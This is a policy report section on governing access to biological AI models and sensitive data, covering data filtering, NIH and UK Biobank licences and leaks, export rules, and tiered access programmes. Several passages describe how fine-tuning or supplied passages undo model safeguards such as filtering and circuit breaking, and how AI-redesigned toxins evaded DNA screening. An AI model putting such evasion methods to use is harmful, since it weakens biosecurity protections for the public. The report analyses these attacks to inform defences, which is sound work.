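The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the models couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no loss of ability on tests of general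 knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

Data filtering withstood fine-tuning for much longer than earlier safeguards had. Developers usually add safeguards after training, and researchers can generally undo them within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each step being one round of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, the longest attack tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to give them the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that disrupts a finished model's handling of dangerous topics.

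But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it isn't much in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering for less than $100 in computing. Suitable text could be hard to get, though. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and people must register to get the collection of papers used in the attacks. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data, more than computing power, may become the main obstacle for an attacker.

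Filtering gave no protection when the user supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, but the user could also have searched without the model. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passages and worked well in combination with filtering. Every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the passages.

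The same weakness could affect biology models. Some protein models look up related proteins while making a prediction, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may work less well for these models.

O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. A data control designed for pathogens might therefore do little against a harm that depends more on a model's behaviour than on its knowledge.

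### Test scores and real harm

A rise in perplexity can't be converted into a number of attacks prevented. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects the scores of protein models to biological risk. Likewise, restoring a score for $79 doesn't mean that anyone can make a weapon for that price, because a prediction still has to work in a laboratory.

Average scores can also understate a model's danger. Black and colleagues point out that someone with harmful aims can tolerate many failures, but a vaccine developer can't. A model with poor perplexity that occasionally produces a working, very unusual virus could be more dangerous than an accurate model that only repeats familiar ones. The researchers want tests that can rule out a particular harm with enough confidence. Most current tests are designed to show that a harm is present, so not finding one is weak evidence of safety.

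The language-model results have a similar limit. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model answered about half of its standard questions correctly. Their filtered models are good evidence that models at that scale lack knowledge when the relevant text is left out, but they don't show how a much more capable model would use reasoning to make up for what it wasn't taught.

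### Why data and weights need controls together

Filtering by one developer achieves little if another publishes a similar model trained on unfiltered data. For example, anyone can download the original ESM-2, whose training data included viral proteins. Training data are also easier to find than weights. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that developers shared the training data for about 46% of the models it examined, while about 23% had open weights.

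The figures from Maiwald and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what each control would add. If no unfiltered version of their largest protein model were public, someone who wanted one could train it from scratch for roughly $19,000 at the prices they use. The training would take about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, at six operations per weight per token.

| | Filtered weights are public | Developer keeps the weights |
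|---|---|---|
| Viral data are public | Fine-tune for under $80 | Train from scratch for about $19,000 |
| Viral data are controlled | Obtain the data, then fine-tune for under $80 | Obtain the data, then train for about $19,000 |

These sums cover only computing, not salaries or failed attempts. They suggest that keeping a small model's weights private would stop casual users but not a small group with some money and skill. For small models, controlling the data matters more than controlling the weights. Controlling the weights becomes more important as models grow. At the same prices, the computing for the largest ESM3 would cost about $3.5 million, which a thief could avoid by stealing the weights.

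Each control also limits the damage if the other fails. An outsider who gets leaked data but not the weights must still pay for training, and one who gets leaked filtered weights must still find the data. Maiwald and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering may need the support of controls on the model or on the data that would restore the ability.

Existing viral sequences are public, so the top row of the table applies to them. Controls on weights can make those sequences harder to use, but not much harder if the model is small. For new laboratory measurements, the main uncertainty is how much a model can learn from measurements of harmless proteins instead.

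Keeping viral data out of every model would also have a downside for medicine. Oliver Crook, a chemist at Oxford who worked on both fine-tuning experiments, told The New York Times (Zimmer, 2026) that "a lot of our science rests on viruses as technology". For instance, doctors use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. Black and colleagues add that models that perform worse on viruses could slow vaccine design in a pandemic.

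Developers may be able to keep some of those benefits by offering different versions to different users. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Roland and colleagues study a way to confine a risky ability to a small part of a model during training. The developer can then remove that part for public release and keep the complete version for trusted users. For models that stay on their owner's computers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without the hazardous text, then giving it access to a restricted database when a trusted user is asking.

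## Licences for human genomic and health data

Medical research has had rules on who can use restricted data for far longer than AI has. NIH has controlled access to individual genetic records since the late 2000s, mainly through an archive called dbGaP. This system works much like an access licence. Unlike the pathogen tiers, it exists to protect the privacy of the people in the dataset.

### A request to NIH, step by step

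NIH maintains or supports 28 repositories of individual human genomic data, 21 of which have restricted access, according to GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit for the United States Congress.

The geneticist does not need NIH funding to apply, but she must hold a senior, permanent post, and her institution must sign the request with her. She names the datasets, describes her project and lists the colleagues who will use the data. Collaborators at other institutions must apply separately. Companies can apply too, unless the participants' consent rules out commercial use.

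A data access committee of NIH staff checks whether the project fits the consent participants gave. Some people agree only to research on one disease, so the committee might refuse to release a heart disease dataset for a schizophrenia study. It also considers whether the research could lead to discrimination against a group.

If the committee approves, an agreement called the Data Use Certification binds the geneticist and her institution. She may use the data only for the project she described. She may not try to identify anyone in the data or share it with anyone not named in the request, and she must report a security breach within 24 hours of discovering it. Since January 2025 she has also had to attest that her institution's computers meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information. COGR, an association of research institutions, describes this standard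 as much stricter than NIH's earlier guidance.

The researcher must reapply every year. The committee reads her progress report and checks that her publications stay within the approved project. When the project ends, she has to destroy the data. If she breaks the terms, NIH can suspend her access or demand a plan to correct the problem.

### Few recorded violations, and few inspections

NIH received about 47,200 requests for data in the 2023 fiscal year, and its committees approved around 78%. Between July 2018 and May 2024, NIH confirmed 40 violations. In ten of those, researchers had failed to cite an NIH database. The others included seven projects that went beyond the approved request, seven security breaches and three cases in which unapproved people got the data. The committees imposed penalties in eight cases.

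GAO found that NIH did not routinely audit whether researchers encrypted the data or locked up their servers. NIH learned of violations from annual reports, whistleblowers and researchers who reported themselves, so the 40 cases are weak evidence of how many violations go undetected. It often waived penalties for researchers who reported a mistake and quickly fixed it, which makes sense for an agency that depends on self-reporting.

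NIH's All of Us programme, which aims to enrol at least a million people, monitors its users more closely. Researchers must work on its cloud platform, which alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data, and the programme carries out random audits. Researchers may not publish findings that correspond to fewer than 20 participants. Even so, FedScoop reports that the health department's inspector general found NIH had not ensured that the platform's operator limited access properly.

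In April 2024, NIH also told its committees to reject all new requests from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela instead of judging them individually. It had doubts about the identity of some applicants, and said it lacked the staff to review more than 2,500 such requests a year. Until then, the committees had approved requests from these countries at about the same rate as requests from elsewhere.

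### When the data become a model

In March 2025 NIH applied its agreement to generative AI. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) classifies a generative model that an approved user trains on controlled data, including its weights, as a "data derivative". The geneticist may train such a model if NIH has approved that use. She may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and she may not keep it after the project closes, though she can ask to renew the project. Pasting controlled data into a public chatbot breaks the agreement.

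Restricting the models themselves is a simple way to close the gap left by rules that cover only datasets, because NIH doesn't have to show that a particular model has memorised anyone's genome. But a harmless model then faces the same restrictions as one that leaks data, and other scientists can't download it to check the results.

NIH doesn't define "generative", so it is unclear whether the notice covers a model that reads a genome and returns a risk score for heart disease. Yet an outsider can sometimes work out from such a model's scores whether a particular person was in its training data.

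NIH presented these limits as temporary, pending fuller guidance. In May 2025 it published its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, seeking ways to prevent leaks while promoting innovation.

In December, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy that would require controlled access for eleven types of human data, including genomes and facial images. Repositories would have to verify each requester's identity and review the request before granting access. Registration alone would not count as controlled access, so BDL-1, the lowest restricted tier for pathogen data, would not qualify. AMIA (2026), a medical informatics association, wanted a more flexible approach based on risk instead of fixed data types, and urged NIH to support AI development inside controlled environments.

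The draft would remove non-human genomes from NIH's Genomic Data Sharing Policy and leave them under NIH's general data-sharing rules. NIH would therefore need a separate policy if it adopted the proposal to grade pathogen data.

### Sending the code to the data

Most NIH repositories let researchers download data, so NIH depends on them to keep their promises afterwards. A trusted research environment reduces that dependence by keeping the data in one place. Many of these facilities follow the Five Safes, a framework from the UK's Office for National Statistics:

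- Safe data: the provider removes names and other identifying details.
- Safe projects: someone approves the purpose of the research.
- Safe people: the provider vets and trains the users.
- Safe settings: the computers make it hard to copy the data.
- Safe outputs: someone checks the results before they leave.

OpenSAFELY, which a team led from Oxford built in 2020 to study COVID-19, is unusually strict about where data is held and used. It covers the family doctors' records of most people in England, which stay in the data centres of the companies that already manage them. A researcher writes code using invented patient records, and the platform runs it on the real ones, which the researcher never browses. Trained staff check the resulting tables and charts for anything that might identify a patient, and the public can see a log of the code that each project ran.

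These checks work well for tables. If a table shows how many people over 60 died after taking a drug, a checker can see whether any figure describes only two or three patients. But nobody can read a file of weights that way. A model with one billion two-byte weights takes up 2 gigabytes, enough to hold about 4,000 bytes on each person in a dataset of 500,000. The model may not have memorised any of their records, but a checker can't tell by looking at the file, and a dishonest user could hide records in it.

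Training a large model requires many specialised chips, which a facility built for statistics may not have. A developer can use synthetic patient records to check that the code runs, but would need repeated runs on the real records to tell whether the model is learning anything useful. The developer would also want to examine individual cases where the model fails.

The facility could keep the weights and let outsiders send questions to the model, though the answers might still reveal something about patients. Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one person. In its basic form, it guarantees that:

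P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

D and D′ are the same dataset with and without one person's records, in either order, and S is any set of possible models. The developer chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, including one person can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model.

This guarantee would not help much with pathogen data. Differential privacy hides individuals while preserving general patterns, and the general patterns are what people want to keep secret about a dangerous virus. A secure facility could serve both fields, but it would need different rules for releasing models in each.

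### UK Biobank's agreement and its leaks

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. More than 22,000 researchers have used the data, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. The charity first let researchers download the data and later moved access to a secure platform. Its recent problems come from both arrangements.

Each research institution that uses UK Biobank data signs a Material Transfer Agreement, normally for three years, according to a report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Its researchers may use the data only for the approved project, must keep them secure and must delete them at the end. UK Biobank may audit the deletion. Since 2024, nearly all new projects have had to use UK Biobank's platform, which blocks downloads of the original data files. Researchers could still download their results,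 and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records.

UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, but it used "safe outputs" to mean that it reviewed researchers' publications. The privacy campaign group medConfidential objected in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment, apparently without checking outputs, and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

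All the exposures below involved data without names or addresses.

| Exposure | What got out or went on offer | How it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-sharing sites, mainly GitHub | Records that researchers posted by mistake with their code | UK Biobank's scans and a Guardian investigation | At least 80 takedown notices; a major US university suspended |
| Sale listing, April 2026 | Records on all 500,000 participants | Anonymous email | Second Xiangya Hospital banned |
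| Sale listing, April 2026 | Some health records | UK Biobank's search after the email | Tongji Hospital banned |
| Sale listing, April 2026 | Code for extracting protein data, with a screenshot of participants' coded identifiers | The same search | Two hospitals banned during the investigation |
| Chinese training company's materials | A screenshot of data | Another anonymous report | Demands for removal, deletion and an explanation |

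Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that one leaked dataset contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. Journals encourage researchers to publish their code, and some researchers accidentally uploaded data with it. UK Biobank now scans for such files daily. Since 30 April 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run a checking tool before they post code on GitHub.

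The sale listings involved deliberate breaches. Two hospitals told UK Biobank that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. UK Biobank believes the people responsible altered the data before exporting it, which let the data pass as results. Vetting the registered researchers had not stopped others from using their accounts.

UK Biobank traced the listings by comparing data samples from the sellers with its own records. That gave it someone to hold responsible, though the source was not always clear. The screenshot in one listing pointed to a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller matched a project in Shanghai. UK Biobank believes none of the listed data were sold, but it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and could verify little independently. An outside risk expert concluded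 that UK Biobank might never have known about the listings without the anonymous email.

A ban stops an institution from getting more data but doesn't remove the copies it already has. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data under the old system, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted their copies. In August, UK Biobank (2026) announced plans to hire two independent organisations to report on deletion.

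The breach also affected honest researchers, because UK Biobank closed the whole platform on 23 April and stopped analyses that were running. Checking every output by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, so it had been developing an automated system instead. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* sets out a phased return from September 2026, with downloads of results to follow once checks are in place. Only institutions that have completed their training, reports and deletions can return, which gives the 700 a reason to comply if they still want access.

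The Oversight Committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, so output checks will not settle how to handle such models. The Committee has asked for a faster review of this risk and for outside research on protections such as differential privacy.

### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

UK Biobank can only enforce a contract and close accounts. The United States has a stronger legal control on foreign access to some of the same kinds of data. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) created 28 CFR Part 202, which took effect in April 2025. It restricts transfers to the six countries that NIH now excludes and to "covered persons", who include companies at least half owned by those countries and foreigners who live mainly in them.

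The rule applies when the data cover more than a set number of Americans within 12 months:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other human 'omic data, such as large-scale protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
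| Certain combinations of personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The rule still covers data after names are removed or files are encrypted. It also covers any amount of certain government-related data, such as the locations of sensitive government sites.

A company may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person. It also may not give a covered person access to bulk human 'omic data through other deals, such as hiring a Chinese laboratory to analyse American genomes. For the other types of data, vendor, employment and investment agreements are "restricted", meaning they can go ahead if they meet security requirements from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. These include strong login checks and measures such as encryption or masking to keep covered persons from seeing usable data. Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data” and National Security* adds that companies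 must commission annual audits and keep records for at least ten years.

The rule is also meant to stop resale through other countries. A company selling data to a foreign buyer must include a contract term that bars the buyer from passing the data to a country of concern or a covered person, as Morrison Foerster's *An Unprecedented Cross-Border Data Regulatory Regime* (2025) explains.

The Justice Department can authorise a transaction that the rule would otherwise block. A specific licence covers one applicant's transaction. A general licence would cover a whole class of transactions without anyone having to apply. When the department issued the rule, it was still consulting industry on whether any general licences were appropriate.

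The rule also covers some AI models. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, gives the example of a US subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern. The subsidiary trains a chatbot on bulk American data, and the chatbot can reproduce that data. If the subsidiary knows or should know that users could extract the data, it may not sell access to covered persons, including its parent company. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting the Transfer of Certain Sensitive US Person* describes a similar case, in which the recipient of AI-generated information knows the algorithm well enough to recover the personal identifiers behind that information.

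Both examples depend on whether someone can recover the data. Under the Justice Department's rule, a company that trained a model on a million genomes would have a strong argument for selling it to a Chinese buyer if it had good evidence that the model leaked nothing. NIH would treat a generative model trained on its controlled genomes as restricted whether or not it leaked data. The two systems also overlap less than they seem to. The Justice Department's rule exempts work under federal grants and contracts, so NIH needed its own ban to stop controlled data going to the six countries.

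The penalties are much heavier than losing an account. The January 2025 text set the maximum civil penalty at $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, with later adjustments for inflation. Wilful violators can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. For the first three months, the department gave low priority to civil enforcement against companies trying in good faith to comply. The audit and reporting duties began only in October 2025, so there has been little time for audits and reports to reveal violations.

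### A model that leaks nothing can still do harm

NIH, UK Biobank and the Justice Department all worry that a model might reveal its training data. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) that the law should also control how people use the model itself.

The starting point is purpose limitation, a principle of European data protection law. An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally may not reuse them for an incompatible one. The principle covers only personal data, but the weights of a trained model often no longer count as data about an identifiable person. Whoever holds the model can then use it for purposes that the people whose data trained it never agreed to.

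Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect depression from patients' voices, and an insurer buys the weights to screen people who call for a quote. The screening harms callers who never gave the hospital any data, even though no patient's recording has leaked. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to limit a model to defined purposes and to control its reuse before anyone is harmed. They think possessing such models gives companies a growing power over the rest of society, which individual consent can't correct.

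One objection is that data law already applies to the insurer. It processes callers' voices to infer something about their health, which European law restricts. Regulators can also treat some models as personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, based largely on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. In the United States, regulators have ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data.

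In the insurance example, these powers may still give a regulator no ground to stop the sale, because the model leaks nothing and the hospital obtained its data properly. The regulator would have to find the insurer and challenge its use of the model. Purpose limitation for models would let the regulator act against the transfer itself, which is an advantage since weights are easy to copy.

The idea is easier to apply to a specialised medical model than to a general-purpose one. The developer of a general-purpose model could state a purpose as broad as "assisting users", which would rule out almost nothing, while a narrow purpose would prevent many harmless uses that nobody had predicted. NIH's notice already comes close to applying the idea to generative models trained on its controlled genomes, since the user may keep the model only while the approved project lasts. NIH can insist on that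 because it controls the data and can refuse the user's next request. A regulator would not have that leverage over someone who trained a model on public data.

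## Verified access to trained models

Much like NIH, a developer that keeps its model's weights can check who people are before letting them use or download the model. Most of these checks are voluntary so far, and each developer sets its own.

### Four risk levels for biological tools

Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. The developer chooses the level by assessing how much the tool could help someone do harm, for example by designing a more harmful toxin or predicting which changes would make a virus more virulent. A tool may move up a level if its developers used new laboratory data, if it can design molecules very unlike natural ones, or if it works across a wide range of organisms.

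| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory tests of its results | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
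| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new measurements of what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

At level 2 and above, API users face the check required for downloads one level lower. Carter and Butchello allow this lighter check because an API's host can still screen requests for high-risk pathogens, question the user or withhold the output, which nobody can do after a download.

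The lighter check is justified only if the host monitors how people use the model, and Carter and Butchello admit that many ways of monitoring biological tools are underdeveloped. At level 2, people can also use the API without identifying themselves, so the host could block a suspicious account but might not know whom to question.

Developers may also disagree about a tool's level. The level 2 example, for instance, works across many kinds of organism, a feature that can move a tool to a higher level. A full risk assessment would need people who understand how weapons programmes work, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers have no access to such people.

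ESM-2, the protein model that anyone can download, looks much like the level 2 example. The framework would therefore be stricter than current practice for new models of that kind, but it could not restrict the copies of ESM-2 that people already have.

### How a developer checks a user

At the lowest level of verification, a user gives a working email address or phone number and shows a connection to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, she also gives stronger proof of identity, perhaps a video call or passport, and evidence that she belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. If access requires a specific project, the developer checks her grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows her plans.

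Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the companies that make synthetic DNA. For risky orders, those companies often also ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. A lighter check makes sense for software because someone still has to turn the design into a physical molecule. That reasoning is weaker for a tool connected to laboratory robots, and Carter and Butchello say such tools may need more oversight.

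Anyone who downloads a level 3 or 4 model would have to agree not to pass it on. As a stronger measure, the developer could keep the weights in a protected facility that blocks copying. Neither measure would necessarily stop a breach like UK Biobank's, in which someone used a registered colleague's account.

### Lessons from six organisations

Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six unnamed organisations that had managed access to biological tools or data, or were considering it.

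Two were United States national laboratories, which already had the computers, lawyers and staff. The most sensitive systems at one laboratory combine AI models with experiments, and outsiders can use them only in person and under supervision. The other runs a detailed epidemic model for federal agencies and briefs them on the results, so the agencies never handle the model. The computing needed for each run limits how often anyone can use the model. The laboratory also has trouble publishing its results, because few journals accept work based on a closed model.

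Smaller organisations had more trouble with money. A foundation that shares datasets for AI training spent a lot of time and money on legal work for its agreements, because no single licence suited all the scientists who supplied data. It had mostly dealt with people it already knew, so it had not yet needed formal identity checks. Another small organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant. Several interviewees wanted standard licences to copy. Most organisations had judged the risk of their tools with little guidance.

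Three of the six were still designing their systems when Carter and Butchello spoke to them. So the interviews are good evidence about the cost of setting up managed access, but weak evidence about whether it keeps dangerous people out.

University laboratories have another reason to avoid managed release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author sits on promotion committees, says that these committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would not count a managed release as a similar achievement. A laboratory would take on years of hosting costs for work that might not help its researchers' careers.

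Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free hosting to developers who manage access properly. Shared platforms could also verify users for many small laboratories. But scientists abroad might not trust a platform run by the American government. One interviewee also said some scientists fear funding cuts or intimidation if they reveal what they are working on.

### Two sets of terms for AlphaFold 3

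AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. At first, scientists could use it only through Google DeepMind's server. After criticism, the company published the code in November 2024 and began giving out the weights on request.

The server is open for non-commercial use, though Google DeepMind limits the range of small molecules users can include in predictions. Researchers request the *AlphaFold 3* weights through a Google DeepMind form. The company decides at its "sole discretion" and usually aims to reply within two or three business days. It forbids anyone to use weights obtained from another source.

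*Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that only people working for non-commercial organisations, including universities, charities, government bodies and news organisations, qualify for the model's weights. On the request form, applicants give their organisation's website and state whether they will share the weights with colleagues, according to Boston University's instructions. The University of Hong Kong's *AlphaFold 3* guide tells each user to request and download a personal copy to comply with the terms.

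These conditions separate commercial from non-commercial users, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. A vaccine company can't get the weights, while a university researcher with bad intentions might. AlphaFold 3 seems closest to Carter and Butchello's level 1 example, so their framework might let anyone download it. Still, Google DeepMind's process shows that a developer can review requests for weights within days.

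### An outside committee for the Microsoft study

In October 2025, *Science* published a study whose data and code could help someone get past DNA order screening. Microsoft researchers and their partners had used AI to redesign proteins of concern, such as the toxin ricin, and found that the new versions could evade the screening software used by DNA companies. They worked with those companies on fixes and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use.

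Government agencies and biosecurity experts disagreed about how much the researchers should publish. Some wanted full disclosure so that others could reproduce the work. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, in which IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, manages access to the data and code in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. A scientist tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she plans to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate researcher doing relevant work. She must then sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

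Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme running. The arrangement allows material to be declassified once the danger has passed, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

Having an outside committee decide is better than leaving the decision to a company with a product to sell, even if Microsoft funds the programme. But the promise of confidentiality may prevent a scientist who finds a mistake in the restricted material from publishing her evidence. The arrangement would also be hard to copy for a popular model, because a committee that can read every request for the data behind one study would need far more staff to do so for thousands of users.

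### OpenAI's cyber and biology programmes

Developers of general-purpose models have large numbers of users and have trouble telling legitimate requests from malicious ones. A company testing its own network may ask a model exactly what a criminal would ask, and a model that refuses both is less useful for defence.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Approved users can turn on a setting that makes the model refuse fewer requests. OpenAI runs a separate programme for biology. The table shows the terms in the second half of 2026.

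| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | Biology research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults, organisations and governments | Businesses and other organisations | Organisations |
| Permitted work | Defence, such as analysing malware and testing fixes | Authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses | Research described in the application, such as vaccine development |
| What approval gives | Fewer refusals on some general models | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to specialised cyber models | Use of general models for biology |

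Even a Red organisation needs further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, and can reach it through the API only from approved internet addresses. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable models for biology can ask for access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model.

According to OpenAI, an individual who wants Blue access needs a paid account, a physical security key and an identity check. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. Companies that want to build these abilities into their own products have a separate partner programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco as examples.

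Approval doesn't remove every safeguard, and OpenAI's systems can still block or slow a request or send it to a different model. Daybreak approval also doesn't include Zero Data Retention, an arrangement for some business customers that limits how much of their activity OpenAI stores. In April 2026, Botcrawl reported that OpenAI might restrict its more permissive models where it had little visibility into the user, including on other companies' platforms.

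The biology programme relies more on the customer to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks an organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against disloyal staff and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline NIH sets for security breaches. If it breaks the terms, it must cover any resulting claims against OpenAI, which gives it a financial reason to supervise its staff.

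Approved users can lose access abruptly. OpenAI may suspend or end biology access at its discretion, without a refund. In Daybreak, an individual can lose approval by switching off the required account security or no longer having a suitable key. OpenAI also withdrew Blue access from some people after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

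### Anthropic's shorter list

Anthropic was more restrictive with Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting access, because Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. At the time, OpenAI was adding more tiers to its own programme so that more defenders could use its tools.

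Limiting access to 40 customers lets a company get to know each one well and leaves fewer accounts for a thief to steal. But a small firm outside the group can't use the model to find flaws in its own systems, and an attacker may later get a similar model. OpenAI's approach reaches more of those firms but depends more on identity checks and monitoring.

Anthropic's caution makes more sense for the first months of a new model, when a few large software makers can fix flaws that affect everyone. It becomes harder to justify as other developers catch up, because attackers may then have an equivalent tool while most defenders are still waiting for access.

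### Who counts as legitimate

Google DeepMind and OpenAI reserve the right to refuse people as they see fit. If an applicant for Daybreak fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. Carter and Butchello want platforms to apply transparent, defensible criteria consistently, and a refusal without reasons falls well short of that.

Companies should have some discretion because a detailed explanation could teach an impostor how to pass next time, and a host that sees an attack under way has to act at once. But these reasons justify a quick suspension much better than a permanent refusal. An independent reviewer could see the evidence in private and correct mistakes without publishing the checks.

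The rules also favour people with an employer. A scientist working alone cannot get access through OpenAI's biology programme. An independent security researcher can apply for Blue but not Red, even if the owner of a system has hired her to attack it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some countries.

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. They would accept a reasonable explanation from someone who lacks the usual credentials, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, not software, to judge it. This would be fairer, but it would also cost more and make it easier for a persuasive impostor to gain access.

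Outsiders can do little to check how well these controls work. GAO could report how many requests NIH approved and how many violations it confirmed, because Congress can have a federal agency audited. OpenAI's biology terms let the company demand documents from its customers but give no one else the right to inspect its decisions.

Companies could publish the number of applications, refusals and suspensions, broken down by country and type of applicant, without revealing how their checks work. Those figures would show whether independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries were getting access, though they would not prove that approved users were safe.

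## United States export licences for model weights and model access

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide who may use their models, but export law lets the United States government take over part of that decision. The government used this power in January 2025 to publish a licensing rule for the weights of models above a compute threshold, which it never enforced, and in June 2026 to send a letter to Anthropic. Anthropic responded by switching off two models for all customers worldwide.

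### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The Department of Commerce keeps a list of goods, software and technology that may need a licence to leave the country. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, added an entry for model weights through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

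Under a technical note to the entry, each item of training data counts as six operations per weight, so a language model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The total includes fine-tuning but not collecting or preparing data.

The note also covers distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training uses unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer must add the operations that produced the data and those that trained the closed model to the new model's total. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁵ operations training a small model, mostly on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model is well under the threshold on its own, but the total would exceed 2.1 × 10²⁶, so it would need a licence too.

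Bureau of Industry and Security officials called compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. They set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored smaller models worldwide and foreign developers offered similar ones. China's draft export rules use the same figure.

The threshold fits general-purpose models much better than specialised ones. BIS justified the rule with the example of a model trained on biological sequences that helps people without expertise make weapons. But training the larger Evo 2 model took only around 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the same count, or 2% of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered it, regardless of which viruses were in the training data.

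### Who needed a licence

A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. If the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed allies, BIS would normally refuse the licence. BIS said it was this strict because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model, and because weights are so easy to copy that one leak could quickly become many.

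A licence exception covered recipients with headquarters in the United States or a listed ally. They could hold the weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China, as long as the facility met security conditions. The text of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archive of AI policy documents, sets out these conditions in detail:

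- An outside assessor had to certify each year that the data centre met a demanding federal security standard.
- The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used.
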